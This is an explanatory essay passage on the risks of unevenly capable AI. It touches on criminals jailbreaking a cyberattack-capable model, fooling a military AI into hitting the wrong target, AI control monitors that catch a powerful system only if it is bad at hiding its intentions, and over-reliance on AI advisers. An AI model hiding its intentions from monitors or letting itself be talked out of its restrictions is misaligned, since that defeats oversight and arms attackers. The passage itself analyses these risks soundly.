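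A system that people can outwit isn't necessarily safe either, because the people who outwit it may be criminals. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at cyberattacks but easy to jailbreak, meaning users can talk it out of its restrictions. Criminals who did this could use the model's skill for their own attacks. An enemy could similarly fool a military AI into attacking the wrong target, and the AI's skill at planning would make the attack more damaging.

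Toner thinks that lasting jaggedness could help AI control, an approach in which people use other AI systems to monitor and restrain a powerful one that they don't fully trust. A monitor can catch the powerful system if that system is bad at hiding its intentions, but a monitor that lacks common sense may approve something that any person would have stopped. Toner therefore wants people to work hard now on AI for safety research and defence, so that those abilities aren't among the ones that lag.

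The danger also depends on how much power people hand over. Drexler expected competition to give people little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI. But they can let an AI shape their decisions without formally giving it control. When Toner asked an audience at an AI conference who used AI for advice on important things in their work or life, almost everyone raised a hand. That audience was hardly typical, but leaders elsewhere may be doing the same.

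An AI adviser with weak common sense is fairly safe as long as the person taking the advice supplies the missing judgement. However, Morris and colleagues warn that people who see a system do something brilliant tend to overestimate how well it does everything else. A minister whose AI has been right about ten difficult negotiations may not check whether its eleventh plan makes sense.
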